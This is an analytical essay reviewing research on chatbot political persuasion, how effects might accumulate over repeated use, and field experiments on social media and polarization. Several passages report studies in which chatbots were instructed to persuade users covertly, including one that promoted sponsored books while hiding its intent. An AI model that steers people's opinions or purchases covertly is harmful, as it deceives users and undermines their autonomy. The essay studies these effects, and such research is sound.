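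Suspicion can also make a chatbot less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, showed people short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The messages made ChatGPT 28 percent less effective at correcting their beliefs. A company whose bias became public might lose influence over the people it most wanted to persuade, even if they kept using its chatbot.

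Shoppers seem much less likely to notice persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of the participants who used a search engine that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22 percent chose one, compared with 61 percent of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, 41 percent chose a sponsored title, and only 15 percent reported noticing any bias.

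After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points. But these participants used the chatbot for a single purchase. People who use an assistant for weeks have more chances to notice that it keeps returning to the same subject, and participants in the basic income experiment also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasion.

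Outside observers could also catch a slanted assistant by sending it the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes, much as the New York Times did with Grok's old prompts. If a chatbot brings up a policy in 11 percent of suitable conversations, an auditor who starts 30 of them has about a 97 percent chance of seeing it at least once. It is harder to know which subject to test. A company that slanted its chatbot on many subjects would therefore be easier to catch, though it would also have more chances to influence people.

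### Would a real company do better or worse?

In some ways the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. Participants had a financial reason to keep talking to the assistant, and the researchers planted stories and questions that led towards basic income. They also chose an issue without a firm party line. Politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, so a voter could change sides without going against their party. The same method would probably do less to change votes for president.

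A determined company would have advantages that the researchers lacked. It could train its model to be more persuasive, which mattered more than model size in the British experiments, and it could allow more than two sentences per conversation. Many of its customers would also have used its chatbot for years. In the experiment, the effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

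Knowing they were in a study may have made participants more resistant. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning about AI persuasion worked about as well as one that also revealed which side the chatbot would take. Even a vague line in a consent form could therefore make people more wary. If that line halved the covert effect, the effect without it would be about 0.07 SD. But participants had read the form weeks before the covert arguments began, so it probably did less than a warning shown just before a conversation.

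The sample could bias the estimate either way. About 52 percent of participants were registered Democrats and 16 percent Republicans, compared with 39 and 31 percent of all registered voters in the three states. Participants were also more likely to have voted in recent elections. They may have been harder to persuade because they were politically engaged, or easier to persuade because they were willing to try an unknown chatbot for months.

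The result may not extend to every kind of covert persuasion, mainly because these users hadn't asked for advice about basic income. Salvi and colleagues' participants were buying books, wanted a recommendation, and had little reason to reject the one they got. Voters who ask a chatbot to choose between little-known candidates are in much the same position, and a single slanted reply may be enough to sway them.

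## Do effects add up over months of use?

Nobody has shown whether months of talking to a persuasive chatbot change political opinions much more than one conversation does. The longest political trial so far appears to be the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which people who received more covert arguments didn't change their opinions more. Other trials of repeated use lasted up to four weeks and mainly measured loneliness, attachment and trust.

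Claims about longer periods therefore extrapolate from short ones. In PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, a researcher who found strong effects after a few minutes asks what will happen when people talk to biased chatbots for years. The researcher's experiment measured opinions only immediately after the chats.

Later conversations might each change a person's views as much as the first did (accumulation). They might change them less, because the person has already heard the best arguments or has little further to move (saturation). Or people might notice the attempt to persuade them, trust the chatbot less and perhaps stop using it (resistance).

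### A simple model of repeated conversations

Accumulation is the easiest of these to calculate. Let *b* be the immediate effect of one conversation, *d* the number of persuasive conversations in each period, and *r* the share of the existing effect that survives from one period to the next. The total effect *S* just after the conversations in period *t* is:

*S*(*t*) = *r* × *S*(*t* − 1) + *b* × *d*

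Suppose someone has one openly persuasive conversation a month. Take *b* as 0.36 SD, the effect of the open conversation about basic income, and *r* as 0.4, roughly the one-month retention in the British policy experiments. The effect is 0.36 SD after the first conversation. A month later 0.14 SD remains, and the second conversation raises the total to 0.50. The third raises it to 0.56 and the fourth to 0.58. The total stops growing when people forget as much each month as they gain, which happens at:

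*b* × *d* / (1 − *r*) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60 SD

Just before the next conversation, 40 percent of this effect remains, or 0.24 SD. On these assumptions, years of monthly conversations have less than twice the effect of a single conversation, and a campaign would gain almost nothing by starting more than four months before an election.

Researchers have measured both *b* and *r*, though in different experiments on different issues. Nobody has tested additivity, the assumption that each conversation adds 0.36 SD no matter how many came before it.

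The effects of repeated conversations can't keep adding up in full indefinitely. If 40 percent of an effect survives a month, about 80 percent survives a week. If each new effect added fully to what remained of earlier ones, weekly conversations would eventually move people by 1.76 standard deviations. That is about 2.4 points on the five-point scale used by Velez and colleagues, enough to turn a typical opponent of basic income into a strong supporter.

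Differences between people provide some evidence for saturation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to a policy (at the 25th percentile of agreement) and 3.7 points among those who were fairly favorable (at the 75th). The lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Someone who has already had several persuasive chats will probably agree more and know more than before, so the next chat may achieve less. But someone a chatbot has just won over may differ from someone who has always supported the policy.

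DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about political bias made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive. The warning also made people less willing to use AI, so suspicion could reduce both the number of conversations and the effect of each.

The table shows the long-run effect, in SD, under three assumptions. Under saturation, the chatbot can move people by at most 0.72 SD, and each conversation covers half the remaining distance to that limit. Under resistance, every conversation has 28 percent less effect, and the number of conversations stays the same.

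| Assumption | Monthly: just after | Monthly: just before the next | Weekly: just after | Weekly: just before the next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full accumulation | 0.60 | 0.24 | 1.76 | 1.40 |
| Saturation | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Resistance | 0.43 | 0.17 | 1.27 | 1.01 |

The assumptions give fairly similar results with one conversation a month, but with one a week, the saturation example gives a third of the effect of full accumulation.

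A constant *r* is also a simplification. In the earlier example of a decline that levels off, 14 percent of a conversation's effect is permanent. This makes little difference after one conversation, but if effects also add up fully, a year of monthly conversations would move people by about 1.05 SD instead of 0.60, and the total would keep growing.

Based on the model, more time alone probably wouldn't have made the covert arguments about basic income much more effective. If *r* is 0.4 and exposure is steady, two months produce 84 percent of the long-run effect. The effect, which Velez and colleagues measured at 0.034 SD, would then level off at about 0.04 SD. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because the added news story and conversation starters increased exposure towards the end. The researchers estimate that reaching as many people without them would have taken 11 more weeks.

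### Heavy users and light users

People choose how much they use a chatbot, and their reasons may also affect their opinions. So if people who already use chatbots a lot hold different opinions from people who use them a little, the chatbots may not be the cause.

Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone's views. Supporters of basic income enjoy discussing it with the chatbot and do so ten times a month, while opponents do so once. Heavy users will then be much more favorable to basic income than light users, and the difference will look like persuasion. Following the same people over time removes differences that existed at the start, but not the effects of later events. Someone who loses a job may start using a chatbot every day to write applications and also become more favorable to basic income, even though the chatbot didn't change their view.

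A trial by MIT and OpenAI found different results for assigned and self-chosen use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the participants exchanged over 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but not political beliefs.

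Participants largely chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from 1 to almost 28 minutes. By the end, those who had talked longer were lonelier, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores.

The assigned conditions made much less difference. In the first version of the paper, people with a voice chatbot were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely, on a scale from 1 to 4, than people with a text chatbot. The summary of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but still reports worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more.

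The first version's voice results also show how easily a randomized comparison can be distorted when people choose how much to use a chatbot. Fang and colleagues controlled for daily minutes of use, but the assigned format had changed those minutes. People talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.6, and the text chatbot for about 4.4.

Five minutes of chatbot use a day was above average in the text group but below average in the voice groups. If people who grow lonelier during the month also turn to the chatbot more, the five-minute text users will be lonelier than the five-minute voice users, even if the format has no effect on loneliness. Comparing everyone assigned to each format, however long they used the chatbot, avoids this problem.

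Even that comparison couldn't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier, because every participant used it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but without a comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season.

In a study of political persuasion, Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion had larger effects on people who had used their assistant most before it began, though most differences between subgroups could have been due to chance. Randomly assigning the hidden instruction among heavy users can show that it changed their views, but not that heavy use made the change larger, because heavy users may also be more trusting or more interested in the subject.

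### Trials of repeated use

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the effects of repeated use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They enrolled 2,028 UK adults in a study with a five- to ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 in a study with a single session. Within each study, they randomly assigned people to one of five chatbot versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking.

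These versions differed in warmth, and attachment was highest with a moderately warm chatbot and lower with the warmest. The appeal of warmth also faded. In the first session, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. A chatbot that persuades people by being warm might therefore lose part of its advantage over a month, although the study didn't test this.

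The researchers also asked whether people believed that AI is really conscious. After a month of conversations, people with a warmer chatbot scored about 5 points higher on this belief than people with a colder one. In the single-session study, the difference was less than 1 point and not statistically significant.

This could mean that a belief changes more with repetition, but the timing of the surveys could also explain much of the gap. The daily users answered just after their last conversation, while the others answered after a month without the chatbot. If a single session had an immediate effect of 2 points and 40 percent of it lasted, only 0.8 points would remain by the later survey. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other, though they recruited both groups from the same pool.

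Half of the participants discussed UK policies with a chatbot that argued in favor of each policy, and they rated their support before and after each conversation. But the main results concern attachment and wellbeing, and the political conversations weren't designed to persuade people repeatedly on one issue. Participants chose from 25 topics, so many probably discussed a different policy each day. An argument for cheaper trains, for example, wouldn't add much to the effect of an earlier argument for longer prison sentences.

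People may also come to trust a chatbot more as they use it, which would make later arguments more persuasive than the first. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice in 15- to 20-minute sessions on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another used a summary of a personal questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

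Over the five days, users of all three versions came to feel closer to the chatbot, see it as more competent and useful, and be more willing to follow its advice. Personalization made little difference to most of these changes. At first it made people less willing to follow the advice, though the gap narrowed for the version that used the questionnaire.

Everyone in the analysis had five sessions, so Akbulut and colleagues couldn't compare more exposure with less. The topic also changed each day, and some topics may have led to more intimate conversations than others. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 108 didn't complete all five, and people who were losing interest may have been more likely to leave. The growing trust is a good reason to test whether persuasion becomes easier with use, but the study didn't measure political opinions.

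### Slant without an instruction to persuade

Accumulation matters most for influence that can occur without anyone intending it. Few people will have an openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot every week, but many ask one for information every day. If the answers consistently lean one way, a small effect could recur hundreds of times.

*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues in which 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two little-known events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's accounts, and others read summaries GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request.

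Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and readers of the chatbot's summaries averaged 3.57. Both accounts were factually accurate, so the difference probably came from emphasis and framing. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* reports that the researchers attribute it to leanings the model acquired in training.

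Karell told Dolan that such effects might accumulate over many uses, but this needs further research. In the simple model, a weekly shift of 0.10 points with 80 percent retention would build up to about 0.5 points. That would require every summary to push the same attitude in the same direction, and few people read about labor history every week. The researchers also chose obscure events because people have firmer views on well-known ones. The total could still grow if summaries on many subjects pushed people's general political outlook the same way.

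The comparison with Wikipedia is useful because many people would read something like it if they didn't use a chatbot. It shows how opinions might change when a chatbot replaces an encyclopedia, but not which of the two accounts is closer to neutral.

Conversations can have a similar effect. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), some people had spoken conversations with a chatbot that openly argued that things had gone "too far" or "not far enough", and others talked with one that took no side. The chatbot that took no side moved opinions 0.37 points toward "not far enough". This was over a third of the shift produced by the chatbot that argued for that position, and about as large as the shift the "too far" chatbot produced in the opposite direction.

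The comparison group had no conversation with an AI, so the shift might have come from thinking aloud about the issue rather than from the chatbot's slant. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tried to separate these explanations. They had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading AI models. The conversations averaged ten minutes, and about 44 percent of participants said the AI had changed their views. The researchers concluded that the measured changes came from discussing the particular issue with the AI, rather than from thinking about it alone or using a chatbot in general.

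The changes also tended to match those in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss policies at length with the help of balanced information. So a shift that nobody instructed a chatbot to produce isn't necessarily harmful. If conversations mostly give people relevant facts, the effects should shrink as people become better informed, but a constant slant in framing could keep moving their views in the same direction.

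Slant could also build up as people pass it on to each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates a network in which AI slightly slants messages about abortion and users adjust their opinions to what they read. When 60 percent of users adopt the AI, average opinion eventually shifts by up to 8.9 times the one-off slant. The simple model produces a multiplier that large only if 89 percent of the effect lasts from one dose to the next. If 40 percent lasts, the multiplier is 1.7. The simulated shift is larger when people hold their original views less firmly, so the result depends on how stubborn real users are.

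### An experiment that would measure dose

A proposal titled *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* outlines a six-month field experiment on ordinary chatbot use. It predicts either that discussion with a chatbot moderates people's views or that the chatbot echoes their views and makes them more extreme. If the second prediction is right, people on the left and right could move apart without changing the average view, so researchers would also need to measure the distance between the two groups.

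To measure how the number of persuasive conversations affects people's views, researchers would have to assign that number at random. They could invite everyone to chat once a week for eight weeks, and give different groups zero, one, four or eight persuasive conversations on the same issue. The other conversations would be neutral, so that every group became equally familiar with the chatbot. Every group that has persuasive conversations should have its last one in the final week, so that people with fewer of them don't also have more time to forget them.

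Regular surveys would show whether the effect levels off, but answering the same question every week may itself make people's opinions firmer. Researchers could check this by surveying a random subset of each group only at the beginning and the end. They should also compare people by the number of conversations assigned, not the number completed, though skipped sessions might not be a big problem in a paid trial. In the month-long study by Kirk and colleagues, 79 percent of participants completed every session.

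Follow-ups one, three and six months after the last conversation would show whether repetition also makes an effect last longer. Duration could matter as much as the size of each conversation's effect. If repetition raised the share of an effect that remains after a month from 40 to 60 percent, the long-run effect of one conversation a month would rise from 0.60 to 0.90 SD, even though no single conversation became more persuasive.

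For openly persuasive conversations, such a trial wouldn't need to be very large. After four weekly conversations, the effect would be about 1.1 SD if effects accumulated fully, compared with about 0.6 SD in the saturation example. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.12 SD, small enough to tell these two results apart.

Covert persuasion would be much harder to study. If each hidden argument adds about 0.03 SD, researchers would need roughly 7,000 people in two equal groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of one extra argument. That is nearly three times the number who completed the final survey in the eight-week experiment.

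## How did research on social media and polarization move from the laboratory to the platforms?

Studies of social media and polarization began with laboratory experiments that showed people partisan content. Researchers later recorded what people read online, and eventually changed people's own feeds for weeks or months. The largest of these experiments, around the 2020 US election, altered much of what people saw on Facebook and Instagram but had little or no measurable effect on how polarized they were. Studies have more consistently found effects on news knowledge, well-being and time spent on the platforms.

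Chatbot research still relies mostly on survey experiments, so the older field gives some idea of which findings survive a move into ordinary life.

### The echo-chamber hypothesis

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser warned that an era of personalization had begun, and many commentators later blamed social media for growing hostility between the American parties. They argued that social media puts people in echo chambers, where they see mostly content from their own side, and that this makes their views more extreme or increases their dislike of the other side.

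Surveys seemed to support this, because people with polarized attitudes reported consuming more like-minded news. But people with extreme views also seek out such news, so the correlation could arise even if the news changed nobody's mind.

Laboratory experiments avoided this problem by assigning partisan content at random. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reviews research which found that like-minded information can polarize people. Most of the experiments were brief and used simulated content, and many gave participants no way to avoid it. They could measure how a partisan programme affects someone who watches it, but not how many people would watch it at home.

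### Browsing records

Researchers turned to records of website visits to learn what people chose to read, without the errors in people's own reports. Nyhan and colleagues conclude from this work that relatively few Americans have heavily skewed information diets, and that news and politics make up a small part of what people look at online. These findings made the idea that most of the public lives in echo chambers look weaker, although an average can hide a small group of people who read a lot of partisan news.

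However, a browsing record shows that someone opened Facebook, not which posts appeared there. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, found that the news sites people reached through Facebook were more extreme and more divided by ideology than the other news sites they visited. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) had earlier concluded from Facebook data that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to limit the opposing news they saw from friends, but their analysis covered only the small minority of users who had stated their ideology on Facebook. None of these records could show whether the posts changed anyone's attitudes.

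### Experiments on people's own accounts

An experiment on Facebook during the 2010 US congressional election had already shown how much researchers could measure on a platform, although it studied turnout rather than polarization. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes how researchers randomized messages encouraging people to vote among 61 million users and matched 6 million of them to public voting records. The messages led about 60,000 more people to vote, and another 280,000 voted because a friend had received one. A laboratory study of isolated participants would have missed this second effect, a spillover from people who received the treatment to people who didn't.

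In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested a popular remedy for echo chambers, showing people the other side. In October 2017 they surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. Democrats got an account that reposted 24 messages a day from conservative politicians, media and campaign groups, and Republicans got a liberal equivalent. To check that people were reading, the researchers had the accounts post a picture of an animal twice a day and delete it before a paid weekly quiz.

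The remedy appeared to backfire among Republicans. Those who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy views, or about 0.11 SD. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which was not statistically significant.

The estimated effect was 0.19 points for Republicans who followed the account all month and 0.60 points for those who answered every quiz question correctly. This difference is weak evidence that the effect grew with attention, because it follows almost automatically from the calculation. Each estimate divides the average effect of the offer, 0.12 points, by the share of people who complied, and a stricter definition of compliance makes that share smaller. Of the 316 Republicans in the treatment group, 181 followed the account and 53 answered everything correctly, so the division gives about 0.21 and 0.72. These are roughly the published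 figures, which also involve other adjustments. The larger estimate assumes that the account had no effect on anyone who missed even one question, which is hard to believe, so the 0.12-point average is much safer to rely on.

The experiment used real messages on a real platform for a month, which a laboratory experiment could not do. But it still paid people to read messages they might otherwise have ignored.

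### Leaving Facebook

Another approach is to have people stop using a platform. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had a random group of users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, were less polarized and reported higher well-being. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

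A later paper by some of the same researchers, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), gives the 2018 experiment's sample as 2,897 people. Leaving Facebook reduced polarization on policy issues by 0.10 SD. Affective polarization, which concerns feelings rather than policies, fell by 0.06 SD, but the drop was not statistically significant.

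A deactivation experiment measures the combined effect of everything on Facebook, including friends' photos, news and advertisements. The result also depends on what people do with the time they save. The 2018 result therefore doesn't show that like-minded posts caused polarization.

A deactivation experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina found the opposite. Asimovic and colleagues (2021) asked people to stay off Facebook for a week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, and these people came to regard other ethnic groups less favorably than did people who kept using it. One plausible reason is that people whose neighbours all belong to one ethnic group meet more members of other groups on Facebook than off it. If so, leaving a platform can have opposite effects in different towns, and we can't assume that an American estimate holds in other countries.

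### Following news from the feed to the voter

Levy's experiment isolated the effect of news. In February and March 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users recruited through advertisements completed a survey. At the end, some were invited to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and others to up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. A control group received no invitation. About half of those invited subscribed to at least one outlet, without being paid to do so. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of the outlets' posts they saw, and they chose whether to read them.

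A browser extension recorded the feeds and news site visits of 1,835 people who kept it installed for at least two weeks. About two months later, 17,635 participants answered a second survey. Together, these data let Levy follow the news from subscriptions to feeds, website visits, and attitudes, whereas earlier studies had mostly covered one or two of these steps.

People offered outlets from the opposing side visited those outlets' websites 79 percent more often, or about three times in two weeks instead of 1.7. Their feelings towards the parties changed much less. Compared with people offered outlets from their own side, their affective polarization was 0.03 SD lower, or 0.06 SD lower among those who subscribed. Policy opinions didn't detectably change, with an estimated effect of only 0.005 SD.

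The comparison between the two kinds of outlet is fairly reliable, because people dropped out of both groups at similar rates. Fewer people dropped out of the control group, so it is less certain whether the opposing outlets reduced hostility or the like-minded ones increased it. Levy's estimates favor the first explanation.

Levy's result concerns a different outcome from that of Bail and colleagues, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The Twitter experiment measured policy views, and Levy found no change in those in either direction. The studies also reached different people. A conservative who gets angry at liberal messages might follow a liberal account for $11, but would be less likely to subscribe to MSNBC without being paid. News outlets may also provoke less anger than the politicians whose messages appeared in the Twitter experiment.

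Levy also found that Facebook showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, even after people had subscribed to the opposing outlets. This supported the worry about filter bubbles, but Levy could only observe the algorithm, not change it.

### Inside Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began a project with 17 outside academics that made such changes possible. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) explains that the academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. The lead academic authors had the final say over the papers.

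The project could use platform data, the records a company holds of what its users saw and did. In the US, 231 million people used Facebook at least once a month. According to Nyhan and colleagues, the median user got 50.4 percent of their content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 percent from sources with opposing political views. About one in five users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. But political content made up only 6.9 percent of what the median user saw, and news 6.7 percent.

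The political news that people did see was much more divided. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes an analysis of 640,000 political news links and 208 million users. On average, the conservative share of the audience was about 35 percentage points higher for the news sources conservatives saw than for those liberals saw. For example, if conservatives made up 70 percent of the audience for a typical conservative's sources, they would make up 35 percent of the audience for a typical liberal's.

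This division was greater in the news that appeared in users' feeds than in the news they could have seen, and greater still in the news they clicked on or shared, so both the algorithm and people's own choices seem to contribute. These findings are compatible with the browsing records, because posts with political news links made up only 3.9 percent of what users saw. People can get one-sided political news and still spend most of their time looking at something else.

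### Large changes to the feed, small changes in attitudes

The project also ran experiments with users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some people feeds that showed the newest posts first, instead of feeds chosen by the algorithm, for three months around the election. Princeton's public affairs school gives the sample as about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds for three months. Nyhan and colleagues showed half of 23,377 Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources.

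| Change to the Facebook feed | What people saw | Time on Facebook | Polarization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newest posts first | Political content up 15%, untrustworthy sources up 69%, uncivil posts down 43% | About 21% less | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | Political news down by more than half, untrustworthy sources down 31% | About 5% less | No significant change |
| Fewer like-minded posts | Like-minded sources down from 53.7% to 36.2% of content | No significant change | No significant change |

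The experiment that showed participants the newest posts first changed several kinds of content at once. It reduced incivility, which might calm people down, but it also increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources, so small effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Participants also spent some of the time they would have spent on the feed elsewhere, and Iyer reports increases for TikTok and YouTube. The result is good evidence that switching off the algorithm would not have reduced polarization much in those three months, but weaker evidence that each kind of content has no effect.

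The experiment on like-minded sources tested the echo-chamber hypothesis more directly. It changed people's feeds by a large amount, 0.77 SD. On seven of the eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and positions on issues, the estimated effect was no more than 0.03 SD in either direction. The eighth, which measured how partisan people's votes and views of candidates were, rose by 0.056 SD, but this estimate was less precise and not statistically significant. Nyhan and colleagues also estimated 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with more extreme views, and none was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

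These null results are more informative than those of a small study, because the researchers can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight measures. For affective polarization, the study could reliably detect effects as small as 0.019 SD, so it would probably have detected one the size of Levy's 0.03 SD.

Even a large change to a feed may involve little politics. The average participant in the treatment group saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. If 13.5 percent of these posts were political, the average share in the chronological-feed experiment, the treatment removed about seven political posts a day. The share of the feed from sources on neither side rose by 10.3 percentage points, and the share from opposing sources rose by 7.2. Participants in the treatment group were more likely to like, share or comment on the like-minded posts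 they still saw.

The extra posts from the other side didn't cause a measurable backlash either. This makes it less likely that ordinary contact with the other side on social media regularly pushes people further apart. The result doesn't refute Bail and colleagues' finding, since few of the posts were political and nobody paid participants to read them.

The project also tested advertising. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, researchers removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks, in experiments with 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. They found no detectable effects on polarization, knowledge, turnout or views of the candidates. Campaigns had aimed most of the presidential ads at their own supporters, so the ads had little chance to convert opponents.

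### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Before the 2020 election, Allcott and colleagues repeated the deactivation experiment on a much larger scale, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Because everyone left for at least a week, both groups had similar reasons to guess what the study was about. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five additional weeks off the platform.

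During those weeks, deactivation cut the share of people using the platform on a given day by about 83 percent. Facebook users spent only about a quarter of the saved time on other apps. They also got slightly less political information from television, radio and news sites. Many had apparently been coming across these outlets' stories on Facebook and didn't look for them elsewhere after deactivating.

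The table compares the effects on polarization with those of earlier experiments. Negative numbers mean less polarization. The results for Levy and for deactivation in 2020 apply to people who actually subscribed or left.

| Experiment | Change | Affective polarization | Policy issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2018 | Four weeks without Facebook | −0.06 SD (not significant) | −0.10 SD |
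| Levy, 2018 | News from the opposing side instead of one's own | −0.06 SD | No detectable change in opinions |
| Nyhan and colleagues, 2020 | Fewer like-minded posts | Within 0.03 SD of zero (not significant) | Within 0.03 SD of zero (not significant) |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Five more weeks without Facebook | −0.031 SD (not significant) | Within 0.04 SD of zero (not significant) |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | Five more weeks without Instagram | −0.030 SD (not significant) | Within 0.04 SD of zero (not significant) |

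The 2018 effect on policy issues didn't reappear. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving Facebook makes less difference during a presidential election, when people encounter political information everywhere. They also asked about different issues than in 2018. Chance may also have contributed, since smaller studies more often produce estimates that are much too high or too low.

The results for affective polarization fit a very small reduction better than no effect, although neither the Facebook nor the Instagram estimate was statistically significant. The Facebook estimate would have been just significant if Allcott and colleagues had tested only that outcome, and the Instagram estimate was almost identical. Averaging the two, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a reduction of about 0.03 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.05. This average ignores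 the correction for testing several outcomes, and the two platforms may not have the same effect. Affective polarization in the US has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so 0.03 SD is about a year and a half of that growth.

The result for votes is also hard to interpret. Among people who left Facebook, Trump's share of the two-party vote was an estimated 1.16 percentage points lower, which could decide a close state if it applied to everyone. This estimate narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. They tested eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. If none of the 16 effects were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 21 percent chance of at least one result this strong. They found no similar effect for Instagram.

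### What changed and what held up

Before the Meta studies, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that most articles linked digital media to more polarization, and that studies designed to identify causes largely found the same. The 2020 Meta experiments weakened the claim that like-minded posts or the ranking algorithm were polarizing Americans substantially over a few months, but they could not test the effects of years of earlier use.

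Levy's data help explain why the older correlations looked so strong. In the control group, people who saw more one-sided news were also more polarized. But experimentally changing the news people saw had only 26 to 34 percent of the effect this correlation implied. Most of the correlation therefore probably came from polarized people choosing partisan news or being shown more of it.

The effects on news knowledge were more consistent. In 2020, leaving Facebook reduced people's knowledge of recent news by 0.098 standard deviations, similar to the result in 2018. For example, people who left were less likely to know that undercover agents had stopped a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. Removing reshared posts also reduced news knowledge among participants, although Guess and colleagues are less sure that this would hold for all users.

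Facebook may spread false beliefs along with news. People who left it were less likely to believe three false claims, including one that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. But the improvement across all the misinformation questions was only 0.042 standard deviations and was not significant after correction. Other evidence is also mixed. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* cites 2016 survey data showing no clear relation between using Facebook and holding false political beliefs.

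People who left either platform also took part in politics less, by 0.167 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.090 for Instagram. Most of the drop was in posting about politics and signing petitions online, which are harder to do without an account. Turnout, which the researchers checked against state voting records, didn't detectably change.

Leaving Facebook appears to improve well-being, but only slightly. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help* reports an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election and combines its results with those of earlier studies. The average improvement across all of them is 0.05 standard deviations.

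Changes in habits were much larger and outlasted the payments. Between the end of the 2020 deactivation and late December, people who had left Facebook for six weeks spent 23 percent less time on it than the comparison group, and those who had left Instagram spent 15 percent less time there.

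## What did the platform experiments leave open?

The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram measured what happened when some users' feeds changed for up to three months during a presidential election. They couldn't measure what years of social media had already done to those users, or what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. Two later experiments on X found political effects, one by moving hostile posts and the other by switching the feed algorithm on rather than off. Chatbot research has several of the same gaps, and outsiders know even less about what chatbots tell ordinary users.

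### A comparison feed that changed

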